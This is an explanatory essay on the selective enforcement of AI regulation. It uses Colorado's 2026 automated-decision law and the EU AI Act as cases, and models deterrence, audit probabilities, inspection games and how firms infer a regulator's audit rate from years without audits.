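# Selective enforcement and the credibility of AI regulation

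## What selective enforcement is and who enforces AI rules

Selective enforcement means acting against some violators of a rule and not others. Nearly every regulator does it, because nearly all of them oversee more firms than their staff can investigate. How carefully firms comply depends partly on what they expect the regulator to do. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied the practice in policing, taxation and labour law. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because legislatures have begun to pass AI laws and assign their enforcement to offices with few staff to spare.

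In the American state of Colorado, for example, the governor signed a law in May 2026 on automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other outputs that help someone decide about a person. From 1 January 2027, organisations that rely on such software for decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits must tell people so. After an adverse decision, they must explain the software's role and, on request, have a human reconsider. The duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC*. A property manager who has two employees and uses such software to rank tenants has the same duties as a national retailer that uses it to rank job applicants.

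Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act gives consumers no new right to sue. In Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), the legislature's budget analysts allowed the attorney general's office $46,190 to pay for four-tenths of one lawyer for one year to write the detailed rules. The first estimate was twice as large, and Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) attributes the cut to new information from the attorney general's department. For the following year the analysts added no staff. They expected the office to sort AI complaints in with all its others and investigate as its resources allowed. When they estimated the extra work for the courts, they assumed that developers and deployers would obey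 the law. A second Colorado law, on chatbots, starts on the same day and also comes with no new staff, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263 Fiscal Note* (2026).

The office was already short of time. Consumers sent it a record 26,993 complaints in 2025, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *National Consumer Protection Week* (2026). In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, it opened 115 consumer-protection investigations and obtained 38 settlements or judgments across all of consumer law, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *FY 2025-26 Strategic Plan Performance Report* (2026). That is about one investigation for every 235 complaints, but the comparison is imprecise because the two periods overlap by only half a year and many complaints describe no violation. Attorney General Phil Weiser told legislators in January 2026, "We can't take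 on every case, including many righteous cases," as Cole reported in *Weiser's record*.

### What counts as selective enforcement

In *The Political Economy of Law Enforcement*, Dewey, Woll and Ronconi (2021) describe four degrees of enforcement. Under full enforcement, which they consider rare, the state always acts against everybody. Under selective enforcement, it pursues some groups and leaves others alone. Forbearance is leniency that the authorities can withdraw at any time, and under nonenforcement nobody ever faces action. Dewey and colleagues reserve the word "selective" for choices made on grounds outside the law, such as race or gender. A wider definition is more useful for business regulation, where the reasons for selectivity are often lawful and ordinary. Under that definition, enforcement is selective whenever a regulator acts against some violators and not others, whether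 because of lack of capacity, stated priorities, who complains, or favouritism.

A pause in enforcement that applies to every firm is not selective enforcement. In April 2026 a federal court ordered Weiser not to start enforcing Colorado's 2024 AI law, or any law amending it, until he had finished his rules and the court had ruled in a suit by the AI company xAI. The order did not rest on the merits of the case. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the state was likely to replace the old law anyway.

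The other is an exemption in the text of the law. California's own rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, do not apply to a business with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue, unless it handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Suppose a small employer rejects applicants based on a software ranking and tells them nothing. In California, the employer has broken none of these rules, so there is nothing to enforce. In Colorado, it may well have broken one, and it benefits from selective enforcement because probably nobody will check.

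### Four sources

**Limited capacity.** Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers that limit how many cases a regulator can investigate and finish. It can shrink while the law stays the same. Good Jobs First's *Protecting All We Care About* (2024) found that key British regulators lost up to 72% of their funding between 2009 and 2019, and it recommends restoring the money. Legislators can also reduce regulators' workload. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (May 2025), Weiser warned that the duties then planned for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, would create "a massive enforcement challenge for our department". He wanted enforcement to focus on developers instead, and small startups to be exempt from having to assess their systems' impact. The 2026 law still covers deployers of every size.

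Capacity determines how many cases a regulator brings. If an office can open 115 investigations, priorities, complaints and favour influence which 115 it opens.

A regulator can announce what it will pursue first. When Colorado published revised draft rules in October 2026, the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations came into compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that such a statement does not bind the office later, leaves the key words undefined and gives firms little basis for planning. The Chamber asked for a delay of at least twelve months or, failing that, for the policy to be written into the rules.

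The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but competition specialists share part of its complaint. Brook and Cseres, in *Priority Setting as the blind spot of administrative law enforcement*, call the choice of cases an "invisible, yet essential" part of enforcement and argue that clear priorities help make authorities credible. The OECD's *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* recommends procedures and public guidance. The remedy for bad priorities is to publish them, give reasons and keep to them. More inspectors would not help a firm that cannot tell what "egregious" means. Priorities can also be too precise. If a regulator made a binding promise to pursue only deliberate violations, every firm would know that carelessness is safe.

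**Dependence on complaints.** Where inspectors rarely look for violations, complaints determine who gets investigated. This works when victims can see the harm, but it works badly for decisions made by software, because a rejected tenant may not know that software played any part. Colorado's law tries to solve this by requiring notices, but a landlord who breaks the rule by sending no notice also removes the most likely reason for a complaint. Good Jobs First lists over-reliance on workers, consumers and citizens to start cases among the main weaknesses of British enforcement.

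People sometimes have nowhere to complain about violations. When new parts of the European Union's AI Act began to apply in August 2026, Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The remedies are an open route for complaints and inspections that regulators start on their own initiative. Extra money spent only on answering complaints faster does not address violations that nobody reports.

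**Political or personal favour.** Officials may spare or pursue a firm because of who its friends or enemies are, and they seldom need to break a rule to do so. *Regulatory Capture in Enforcement* (2016), an essay in the legal journal The Regulatory Review, lists the small decisions in any caseload, such as whether to open a case, spend more on it, add charges, settle or drop it. Each decision leaves room for judgment, and the theory of regulatory capture holds that officials too often use this discretion to benefit well-placed interests. Officials can also favour a whole class of firms without being bribed. Dewey and colleagues cite Bavaria, where local politicians under pressure from tax competition reduced inspections of small and medium-sized businesses.

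The remedies for favouritism are to make the enforcer independent of politicians, require written reasons for its decisions, subject them to outside review and, at the extreme, limit its discretion by law. A larger budget would not help, because an office with the same loyalties would make the same choices in more cases. If the favouritism reflects a policy, such as leniency towards small firms, legislators can write it into the law as an exemption, where voters can see it.

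The four sources are hard to tell apart from outside, because in each case a firm broke a rule and nothing happened. Dewey and colleagues suggest that weak capacity should keep enforcement low year after year, whereas sudden swings are a sign that officials could act and chose when to do so. Colorado's figures show how uncertain this test is. The consumer office obtained 40 settlements in fiscal 2024, 17 in 2025 and 38 in 2026, while the number of investigations it opened barely moved until it rose to 115 in the last year. A change in officials' willingness to enforce could explain the dip in 2025, but so could a few long cases that closed late. In *Forbearance*, Holland (2016) developed more careful methods for distinguishing politicians who cannot enforce a law from those who will not, and argued that politicians often withhold sanctions to win votes. Identifying the source matters because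 each remedy works on only one of them. More funding, for example, will change little if the cause is favouritism.

### Credibility

Selective enforcement affects behaviour through credibility, the extent to which regulated firms believe that the regulator will find and punish a violation. Max Weber, whom Dewey and colleagues quote, already defined law partly by the probability that a staff of people will use coercion to secure compliance. Credibility is firms' estimate of that probability, which may be too high or too low and can differ between two firms under the same rule.

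A large penalty is credible only if firms expect it to be enforced. Colorado's legislature voted in 2019 to raise the maximum consumer-protection penalty from $2,000 to $20,000 per violation, but no vote can make a firm expect an investigation. The maximum can also be much higher than the fine a firm is likely to face. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give a firm 60 days' notice of an alleged violation of the AI law, and cannot seek civil penalties if the firm corrects it in time. Firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly may lose this protection. A firm that breaks the law carelessly for the first time will therefore probably not be fined, even if the office finds out.

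The number of fines does not measure credibility either. If 1,000 firms are subject to a rule, the regulator issues 10 fines whether 20 firms violate it and half are caught, or 500 violate it and one in fifty is caught. A year without fines could mean that every firm complied or that the regulator did not enforce the rule. *Smart Enforcement*, a 2018 article in the European Journal of Law Reform, makes the related point that claims about weak deterrence are hard to prove without a reliable estimate of how many firms comply.

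Credibility is a belief, so it can form before a regulator acts. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle the risks of AI, and advised policymakers to use "the signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get firms to build up their own expertise. The evidence behind that advice is mostly what practitioners told researchers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

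Beliefs about enforcement can also rest on the wrong facts. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), published on a Czech site for startups in September 2026, told readers that with 36 officials the EU could enforce the AI Act only selectively, so the near-term danger was a complaint rather than a random audit. It advised them to use the time to prepare. But those 36 people work in a European Commission unit that evaluates AI models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Czech company that uses AI to assess its employees would answer mainly to Czech authorities, which have their own staff.

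### Who enforces what

In the European Union, the AI Act divides enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including those listed as high-risk on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, such as software that sorts job applications. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement now test the EU's single market more than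 differences in national rules do. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce many of the state AI laws, and some states are giving new offices a role in overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Courts decide copyright disputes when owners sue. Data protection and competition authorities enforce their own laws, most of which predate the AI statutes, against AI developers as they do against any other company.

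One company can be subject to most of these enforcers at once, and each chooses its cases separately. Their limited capacity may change what developers do, and the effect may differ between large and small ones. A large developer is easy to find but can afford a long legal fight, while a small one may go unnoticed or be unable to pay a fine.

When a regulator can bring only a few cases, some rules keep more of their force than others, and Colorado's two laws already differ in this respect. Chatbot operators must send the attorney general a yearly report, which the office must publish, so anyone who looks can see when a well-known operator's report is missing. But few people outside a lender can see whether its human reviewer really reconsidered an application.

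## How the size and likelihood of a penalty shape compliance

Economists usually model a firm's decision to comply as a comparison between what it gains by breaking a rule and what it expects to lose. Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, gave this comparison its standard form. Becker argued that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by spending the same time and money on something else, and he saw no need for a special psychology of offenders. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery.

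In Becker's notation, Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U is utility, the value a person places on a given income. The expected utility of the offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

A risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average result, breaks a rule when its gain from doing so exceeds the expected penalty, p × f, where p is the probability of punishment and f is the fine. The lowest probability of punishment that deters the firm is therefore the gain divided by the fine.

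Under the EU AI Act, a developer of general-purpose AI models with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If leaving out work that the Act requires would save the developer €30 million, the saving is 5% of the maximum fine, so the developer complies if it puts the chance of paying the full fine above 5%.

Delay raises the chance of punishment needed to make compliance worthwhile. The developer saves €30 million now by not complying, but would pay the fine only after an investigation and perhaps an appeal. If it would pay four years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, a €600 million fine is worth about €410 million today, and the chance of punishment must exceed 7.3%. The €600 million is also a maximum. A developer that expects to pay a tenth of it complies only if the chance of punishment is above 50%, even without any delay.

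Firms often comply more than the size and likelihood of the penalty would warrant, so a model based on those two factors predicts poorly how many will obey. It is more useful for estimating how much a higher fine or an extra inspection would increase compliance.

### Why high fines and few inspections look efficient

A government has to pay for inspectors, lawyers and courts to raise the probability of punishment. Raising the fine costs it almost nothing, because a fine only moves money from the violator to the public. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the government can halve the probability, double the fine and get the same compliance for less money. It can repeat this until inspections are very rare and fines enormous. For the large developer, a 1% chance of a €3 billion fine deters as well as a 5% chance of €600 million.

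*A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) describes the extreme case of relying on large fines instead of frequent detection, where the fine equals a person's entire wealth and detection is as rare as a fine that large allows. Becker thought the savings on enforcement might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted offenders severely but caught few of them. Legislators now face the same temptation. Colorado's legislature could raise its maximum consumer-protection penalty tenfold by a vote alone, but hiring more investigators would have required funding.

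### Limited assets and low caps

The argument assumes that the violator can pay. Suppose a small developer saves €400,000 by skipping required work, and the regulator could fine it €15 million, the fixed amount that the AI Act sets beside the 3%. If the company could pay in full, a 2.7% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. But if it can pay only €2 million, it loses €2 million whether the fine is €3 million or €15 million, and the chance would have to be 20%.

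Economists call a party judgment-proof if it has too little money to cover the liability it could face. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it cannot lose more than it has. A rich company can also deliberately limit its losses by putting risky work in a subsidiary with little money.

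The effect of limited assets on compliance depends on the liability rule. In Shavell's model, if injurers must pay whenever an accident happens, those with very few assets take no care at all, and the rest take more care the more they own. A rule that holds them liable only if they were careless works better, because taking proper care then removes their liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely. Under this rule, some injurers take full care even though they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Many regulatory duties resemble the second rule, since a developer that does the required work owes no fine. But the poorest firms still have a financial reason to skip the work. At a 5% chance of punishment, skipping it to save €400,000 is worthwhile for any company that could pay less than €8 million.

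A law that covers both developers therefore has a problem that no single fine solves. Polinsky and Shavell found that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest parties and may be lower than that of most. For example, if the regulator acts against 20% of violators, which is often enough to deter the small developer, a fine of €150 million is enough to deter the large one, and a fine of €600 million gives it no more reason to comply. But the regulator must then bring many more cases.

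Legislators could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance, which poor firms have little reason to buy voluntarily. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) explains that both requirements have drawbacks. Asset requirements may keep some small firms out of an activity they should be free to pursue. Compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe how careful a customer is, and weakens it when they cannot. An insurer that cannot judge a developer's testing would charge careful and careless developers the same premium.

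A cap on fines can have the same effect on a firm with plenty of money. Suppose a law limits the fine to $1 million per violation, and the duty costs $5 million a year to perform. A firm certain to be fined for one violation a year would still save $4 million by not complying, so the fine alone cannot deter it. Whether the fine can deter therefore depends on how the law counts violations. If each user who received no warning counts as one, a thousand users raise the maximum to $1 billion, and a 0.5% chance of paying that amount matches the cost of the duty. If a whole year without the required work counts as one, the maximum stays at $1 million, and hiring more inspectors will not make the fine large enough to deter.

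### Risk, error and graded penalties

Rare, very large fines can also reduce government revenue, a loss that Becker's saving on enforcement leaves out. Take a business owner who dislikes risk and has €100,000, including the gain from a violation. If the owner's utility is the square root of wealth, a common way to represent this dislike, a 50% chance of a €20,000 fine deters as well as a 5.3% chance of losing everything. The second penalty requires far fewer inspections, but it collects an average of about €5,300 from each violator instead of €10,000. The owner is no better off despite paying less on average, because the extra risk cancels out the benefit. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008), the lost revenue can outweigh the saving on enforcement and leave society worse off.

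Mistakes weaken deterrence more directly. The economist George Stigler pointed out in his 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) that convicting innocent people encourages the offence, because it reduces the extra risk of committing it. Suppose a developer that complies still has a 1% chance of wrongly receiving the €600 million fine. Breaking the rule raises its risk from 1% to 5%, which adds only €24 million to its expected penalty. That is less than the €30 million it saves by breaking the rule, so the regulator needs a 6% chance of fining violators to deter it. Wrongful fines are more likely where a rule is vague.

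A larger fine also does more harm when it is imposed by mistake. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) modelled an organisation, such as a lender, that scores applicants and audits what they report. Applicants in the model respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, as in Becker's simplest case. An organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checking. The same conflict can arise between a regulator that wants to save money and the firms it might wrongly accuse.

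Stigler's best-known objection is that if a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence, and it disappears when every offence brings the maximum penalty. A developer that already expects the highest possible fine for omitting a safety report risks no further fine by also hiding an accident. Small developers reach this point sooner, because a company that would lose all of its €2 million for one violation has no more money to lose for a second.

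Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with the size of the offence. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied the case where the authorities monitor every level of an activity equally often but can prosecute and punish each level differently. They found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. This is an economic reason to exempt trivial violations regardless of the firm's size.

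### The chance of detection

The probability of punishment combines several separate events. An inspector has to visit the firm, look in the right place and recognise what is wrong, and the authority then has to complete a case. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the middle steps, in which a firm has n controls, meaning safeguards or procedures that an auditor can check. The auditor inspects m of them in each audit and notices a deficiency in an inspected control with probability d. Over c audits, the probability of finding a given deficiency is

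1 − (1 − dm/n)^c

Suppose one of 20 controls has a problem, and an audit inspects 8 of them at random, with an 80% chance of noticing the problem if it inspects the faulty one. One audit finds the problem with probability 0.32, and at least one of three independent audits finds it with probability about 0.69.

The formula assumes that audits are independent, so an auditor who missed a problem last year may well notice it this year. That is doubtful for AI systems if auditors lack the expertise or access to recognise some kinds of failure at all. Suppose the 80% means that auditors always recognise four-fifths of deficiencies and never recognise the rest. The probability of finding a deficiency is still 0.32 with one audit, but it is 0.63 with three and cannot exceed 0.80 however many audits there are.

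If the regulator inspects one developer in ten during the relevant period, an inspection finds the violation with probability 0.32, and half of the findings end in a fine, the large developer's overall chance of a fine is 1.6%. Its expected penalty is then €9.6 million, against a saving of €30 million. If the inspectors examined all 20 controls and missed nothing, the chance would rise to 5%, and the expected penalty would only just match the saving, even if the developer paid at once.

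Darapaneni and colleagues argue that regulators should detect more violations in each audit, for example through automated checks, and aim inspections at likely problems, rather than hire more auditors. They study India's data protection law, which requires the largest data processors to undergo an independent audit every year. Where most firms are never audited, better audits help much less, and the number of firms inspected matters more.

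A small number of audits can expose a developer that neglects a duty throughout its work, but will often miss one that breaks a rule only once. For checks on whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI systems produce for them, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends giving auditors wide discretion over what to examine while choosing a portion at random. If a quarter of the audited items would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same arithmetic, if only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits.

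A firm can also pretend to comply. In one of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's examples, an applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and being caught costs 2. If auditors detect 5% of fakes, faking costs 0.3 on average and the applicant fakes. If they detect 40%, it costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. The applicant's choice changes at a detection rate of 20%. A developer that must submit test results can similarly run the tests or invent the results, and a regulator that checks only whether a report has arrived does not raise the expected cost of inventing them.

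### Costs beyond the fine

A fine is often only part of what a violation costs. If the Commission also restricted the large developer's access to the market, and it lost €1 billion in profit as a result, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 5% to 1.9%. Restricting market access can also deter small firms that have little money to pay a fine. Suppose the small developer could pay only €2 million, but investors value it at €10 million because of its prospects. An order that ended the business would eliminate that €10 million in value, so the necessary chance would fall from 20% to 4%.

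A punished firm may also lose customers. Darapaneni and colleagues add reputational loss to the fine, so a firm complies when compliance costs less than the probability of punishment multiplied by their sum. In their illustration, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion and the lost reputation is worth 1 billion. The probability of punishment needed to make the firm comply is then 2.9%, compared with 4% for the fine alone. The reputation figure is an assumption, and it would be close to zero for a firm whose customers never hear about the case. But customers can also leave after a newspaper report even if the regulator does nothing.

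Damages owed to injured people raise the cost of a violation for a firm that can pay them. They add little for a judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay what it owes. If a firm has only €2 million and the fine is larger than that, the victims and the regulator are claiming the same money. Personal liability puts managers' own money or careers at risk, so it can deter the manager of a company with no assets. It can also deter the manager of a large company who would otherwise leave shareholders to pay the fine.

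### Whether certainty deters more than severity

Lawyers and judges have long believed that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its size. Becker quotes Lord Shawness, who said in 1965, "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." In the simple version of the model, the two matter equally, because a 10% increase in either raises the expected penalty by the same amount. But Becker showed that when attitudes to risk are included, people who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, while people who like risk respond more to a higher probability.

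Becker cited two early statistical studies, by Smigel in 1965 and Ehrlich in 1967, that compared rates of seven serious crimes, including murder, robbery and car theft, across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker inferred that offenders liked risk, at least at the punishments then in force.

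These data are weak evidence about companies because they describe individuals who committed felonies more than sixty years ago. Differences between states may also have causes other than punishment. If the studies used Becker's definition of the probability of conviction, which is convictions divided by offences, a state that overcounts offences will appear to have both more crime and a lower chance of conviction, even if punishment deters nobody.

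For a judgment-proof firm, the likelihood of a penalty matters more than its size, whatever the firm's attitude to risk. The small developer ignores any increase in a fine above €2 million but responds to every increase in the chance of paying. The large developer could pay the whole €600 million, so neither the arithmetic nor the felony studies show whether a regulator would do better to raise its fines or to bring more cases. Faster enforcement would help in either case. If the large developer had to pay after one year instead of four, the present value of the fine would rise by a third, from about €410 million to €545 million.

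## How firms judge whether a regulator will act

The calculations so far treated the chance of punishment as a fixed number. But a regulator chooses how often to inspect, and it may inspect less when it expects firms to comply. The firm and the regulator therefore each have to guess what the other will do. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game.

### The inspection game

Suppose an AI developer must test a model before releasing it. The developer chooses whether to run the tests and the regulator chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. A developer that skips the tests gains g if the regulator doesn't inspect and loses f if the regulator catches it. Each inspection costs the regulator c. The regulator gains r from catching a violation, perhaps in prestige or public approval, and loses l from missing one, for example because the public blames it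 for the harm.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | developer 0, regulator −c | developer 0, regulator 0 |
| **Developer violates** | developer −f, regulator r − c | developer g, regulator −l |

If r + l is greater than c, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the developer always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting. The developer would then start skipping tests, and the regulator would resume inspections. In the stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, each side acts unpredictably, with probabilities that give the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

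Let p be the probability of inspection. Violating earns the developer (1 − p)g − pf on average, and complying earns it nothing. The two are equal when

p = g/(g + f)

Let v be the probability of violation. Inspecting earns the regulator vr − c on average, and not inspecting earns it −vl. These are equal when

v = c/(r + l)

The loss f is the fine minus the developer's gain g, so g + f is the whole fine. The first formula is therefore the same threshold as before, the gain divided by the fine. The second formula is new and does not include the fine.

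Let g be 10, c be 2, r be 4 and l be 6. If the fine f is 90, the regulator inspects with probability 10%. If the legislature raises f to 190, the probability falls to 5%, but developers still violate 20% of the time. This result is known as the penalty paradox. If the higher fine did make developers more careful, inspections would find fewer violations, and the regulator would inspect less often until skipping the tests was as worthwhile as before. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, proposed this as a reason why many field studies fail to find less crime where punishments are higher.

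The paradox depends on the regulator's incentives and capacity. If the regulator keeps the fines it collects, r rises with f. With r equal to f, raising f from 90 to 190 would cut violations from 2.1% to 1.0%. Capacity matters even more for an office with few staff. If a regulator can inspect only 3% of developers and deterrence requires inspecting 10%, every developer violates. Raising f to 190 changes nothing, because deterrence still requires inspecting 5%. Once f passes about 323, a 3% chance of inspection is enough, and violations fall from 100% to 20%. Cheaper inspections also reduce violations. If c falls from 2 to 1, a regulator with ample capacity still inspects 10% of developers, but only 10% of developers violate.

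### Announcing an audit rate

The result changes if the regulator can commit, meaning that it binds itself in advance to an inspection policy it may later prefer to drop. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 11% of developers, and they believe it. If f is 90, a developer that skips the tests now loses 1 on average, so all of them comply. The regulator spends 0.22 per developer on inspections. Without the announcement, it would lose an average of 1.2 per developer, because it would miss violations or pay to look for them. If f is 190, announcing 6% is enough, and the regulator spends 0.12. Under commitment, a higher fine does reduce inspections without reducing compliance, as Becker argued.

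But once every developer complies, each inspection costs 2 and finds no violations. The regulator would save money by quietly skipping inspections, and developers who foresee this will not believe the announcement. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, add that governments usually delegate enforcement to agencies with their own motives. They cite a 2015 ranking of competition authorities that focused on successful prosecutions, which gives an authority little credit for inspecting law-abiding firms.

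Some regulators can nevertheless commit to an enforcement policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model assumes commitment, which they consider realistic where the checks are public or fixed by an institution, such as supervised exams or credential checks that a statute requires. In the 1980s and 1990s, American water law likewise required each authority to inspect every major discharger at least once a year. A regulator can more easily abandon a policy it has only announced, which was part of the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about Colorado's enforcement priorities.

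### Behaviour in the laboratory

People do not behave quite as the equilibrium implies. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play 30 rounds of an inspection game at the University of Leipzig. In each round, two participants could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could pay to check whether they had stolen. Stealing earned 5 points. The punishment was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Half of the sessions reversed the order so that practice could not explain the results.

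In equilibrium, inspectors would check 83% of the time under the low punishment and 20% under the high one, and participants would steal half of the time under both. In the experiment, the higher punishment reduced both inspections and theft. Inspectors checked less often than the equilibrium rate when the punishment was low and more often when it was high, and thieves responded to the inspections they faced. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters because people reason about each other imperfectly. Their result supports the part of the paradox in which a higher penalty makes inspectors less active.

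*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred violations in an inspection game. This game is a weaker test of the paradox, however, because its fines should deter violations even if all players are perfectly rational.

A more recent experiment, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach's *Opening the Black Box* (2026), separates what enforcers do from what potential offenders expect. It assigned 675 people to groups of three. One member could take money intended for charity. The others controlled the sanction and the probability of detection, and a higher probability cost more. Detection rose with the sanction when a participant chose the sanction, the opposite of the paradox, but not when a computer drew it at random.

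The potential takers saw the sanction but not the probability of detection. The researchers paid them for guessing that probability correctly at each sanction level, and the average guess was nearly the same at every level. A legislature that raises a maximum fine should therefore not count on firms to infer that inspections will increase. But the participants played only once and had no enforcement record to study, whereas a company can watch a regulator for years.

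### Learning from silence

A firm that doesn't know its regulator's audit rate can estimate it from the audits it sees. As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm thinks its regulator is equally likely to be strong, with a 40% chance of auditing it each year, or weak, with a 5% chance. The probability of three years without an audit is 0.6³, or 21.6%, if the regulator is strong and 0.95³, or 85.7%, if it is weak. After three such years, by Bayes' rule, the chance that the regulator is weak is 85.7/(85.7 + 21.6), or about 80%.

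| Years without an audit | Chance that the regulator is weak | Expected audit rate next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 61% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 71% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 80% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 86% | 9.8% |

If g is 10 and f is 90, the firm complies as long as it expects an audit rate above 10%. After the fourth silent year it no longer expects that, so it starts to violate, even though the regulator may be strong and simply not have audited this firm. If f were 190, an expected rate of 5% would be enough. Even the weak regulator audits that often, so the firm would comply however long the silence lasted.

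*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a regulator that also reacts to the firm. A firm and an inspector meet repeatedly, and neither knows the other's type. Some firms always comply, while others weigh gains against losses. Some inspectors are constrained and audit at a fixed low rate. The rest are functioning inspectors who choose between low and high effort, and even at low effort they audit more often than constrained ones. Both sides see whether an audit took place. The payoffs are those of the inspection game, except that an audit finds a violation only with probability d, which raises the audit rate needed for deterrence in a single period to g/[d(g + f)]. If audits miss half of the violations they could find, the required audit rate in the earlier example rises from 10% to 20%.

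Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained. Lukyanov proved that, under certain conditions on payoffs and starting beliefs, enough such periods in a row lead every firm that weighs gains and losses to violate. Violations are then so common that every unconstrained inspector makes its greatest effort, yet the firm still expects too few audits to be deterred. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Further periods without an audit deepen the trap because the firm cannot see the inspector's effort.

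In a worked example with two periods, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time, and a functioning one audits 10% or 98% of the time, depending on effort. The firm begins 72% sure that it faces the constrained type. The probability of a violation is 46% in the first period. After a single missed audit, it rises to 95%, and the expected audit rate falls from 20% to 13%, even though a functioning inspector would now audit 98% of the time. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a violation is 15%.

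A clean audit, one that finds no violation, reverses what a firm inferred from years without audits, because a strong regulator is far more likely than a weak one to audit. In the illustration where a strong regulator audits at a rate of 40% a year and a weak one at 5%, a clean audit after three years without one cuts the firm's estimate of the chance that the regulator is weak from 80% to 33%. The expected audit rate rises from 12% to 28%, higher than at the start. In Lukyanov's model the audit also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is one that always complies.

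A list of fines cannot have this effect, because it leaves out audits that find no violation. Suppose the firm sees only the fines imposed on one comparable firm, which violates the rules 20% of the time, and every audit of a violator ends in a fine. A strong regulator would then fine that firm in 8% of years and a weak one in 1%. Three years without a fine would raise the firm's estimate of the chance that the regulator is weak only from 50% to 55%. The list may also be empty because the regulator deters everyone. Colorado's count of investigations is more informative here than its count of settlements, but neither shows how many cases concerned AI.

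The model also implies that a steady minimum of inspections protects credibility better than occasional bursts. Lukyanov compares two systems that both audit 25% of the time on average. In one, constrained inspectors audit 10% of the time and functioning ones 70%. In the other, the rates are 20% and 40%. After one missed audit, the expected audit rate falls to 16% in the first system but only to 24% in the second. The comparison leaves out the cost of raising the minimum.

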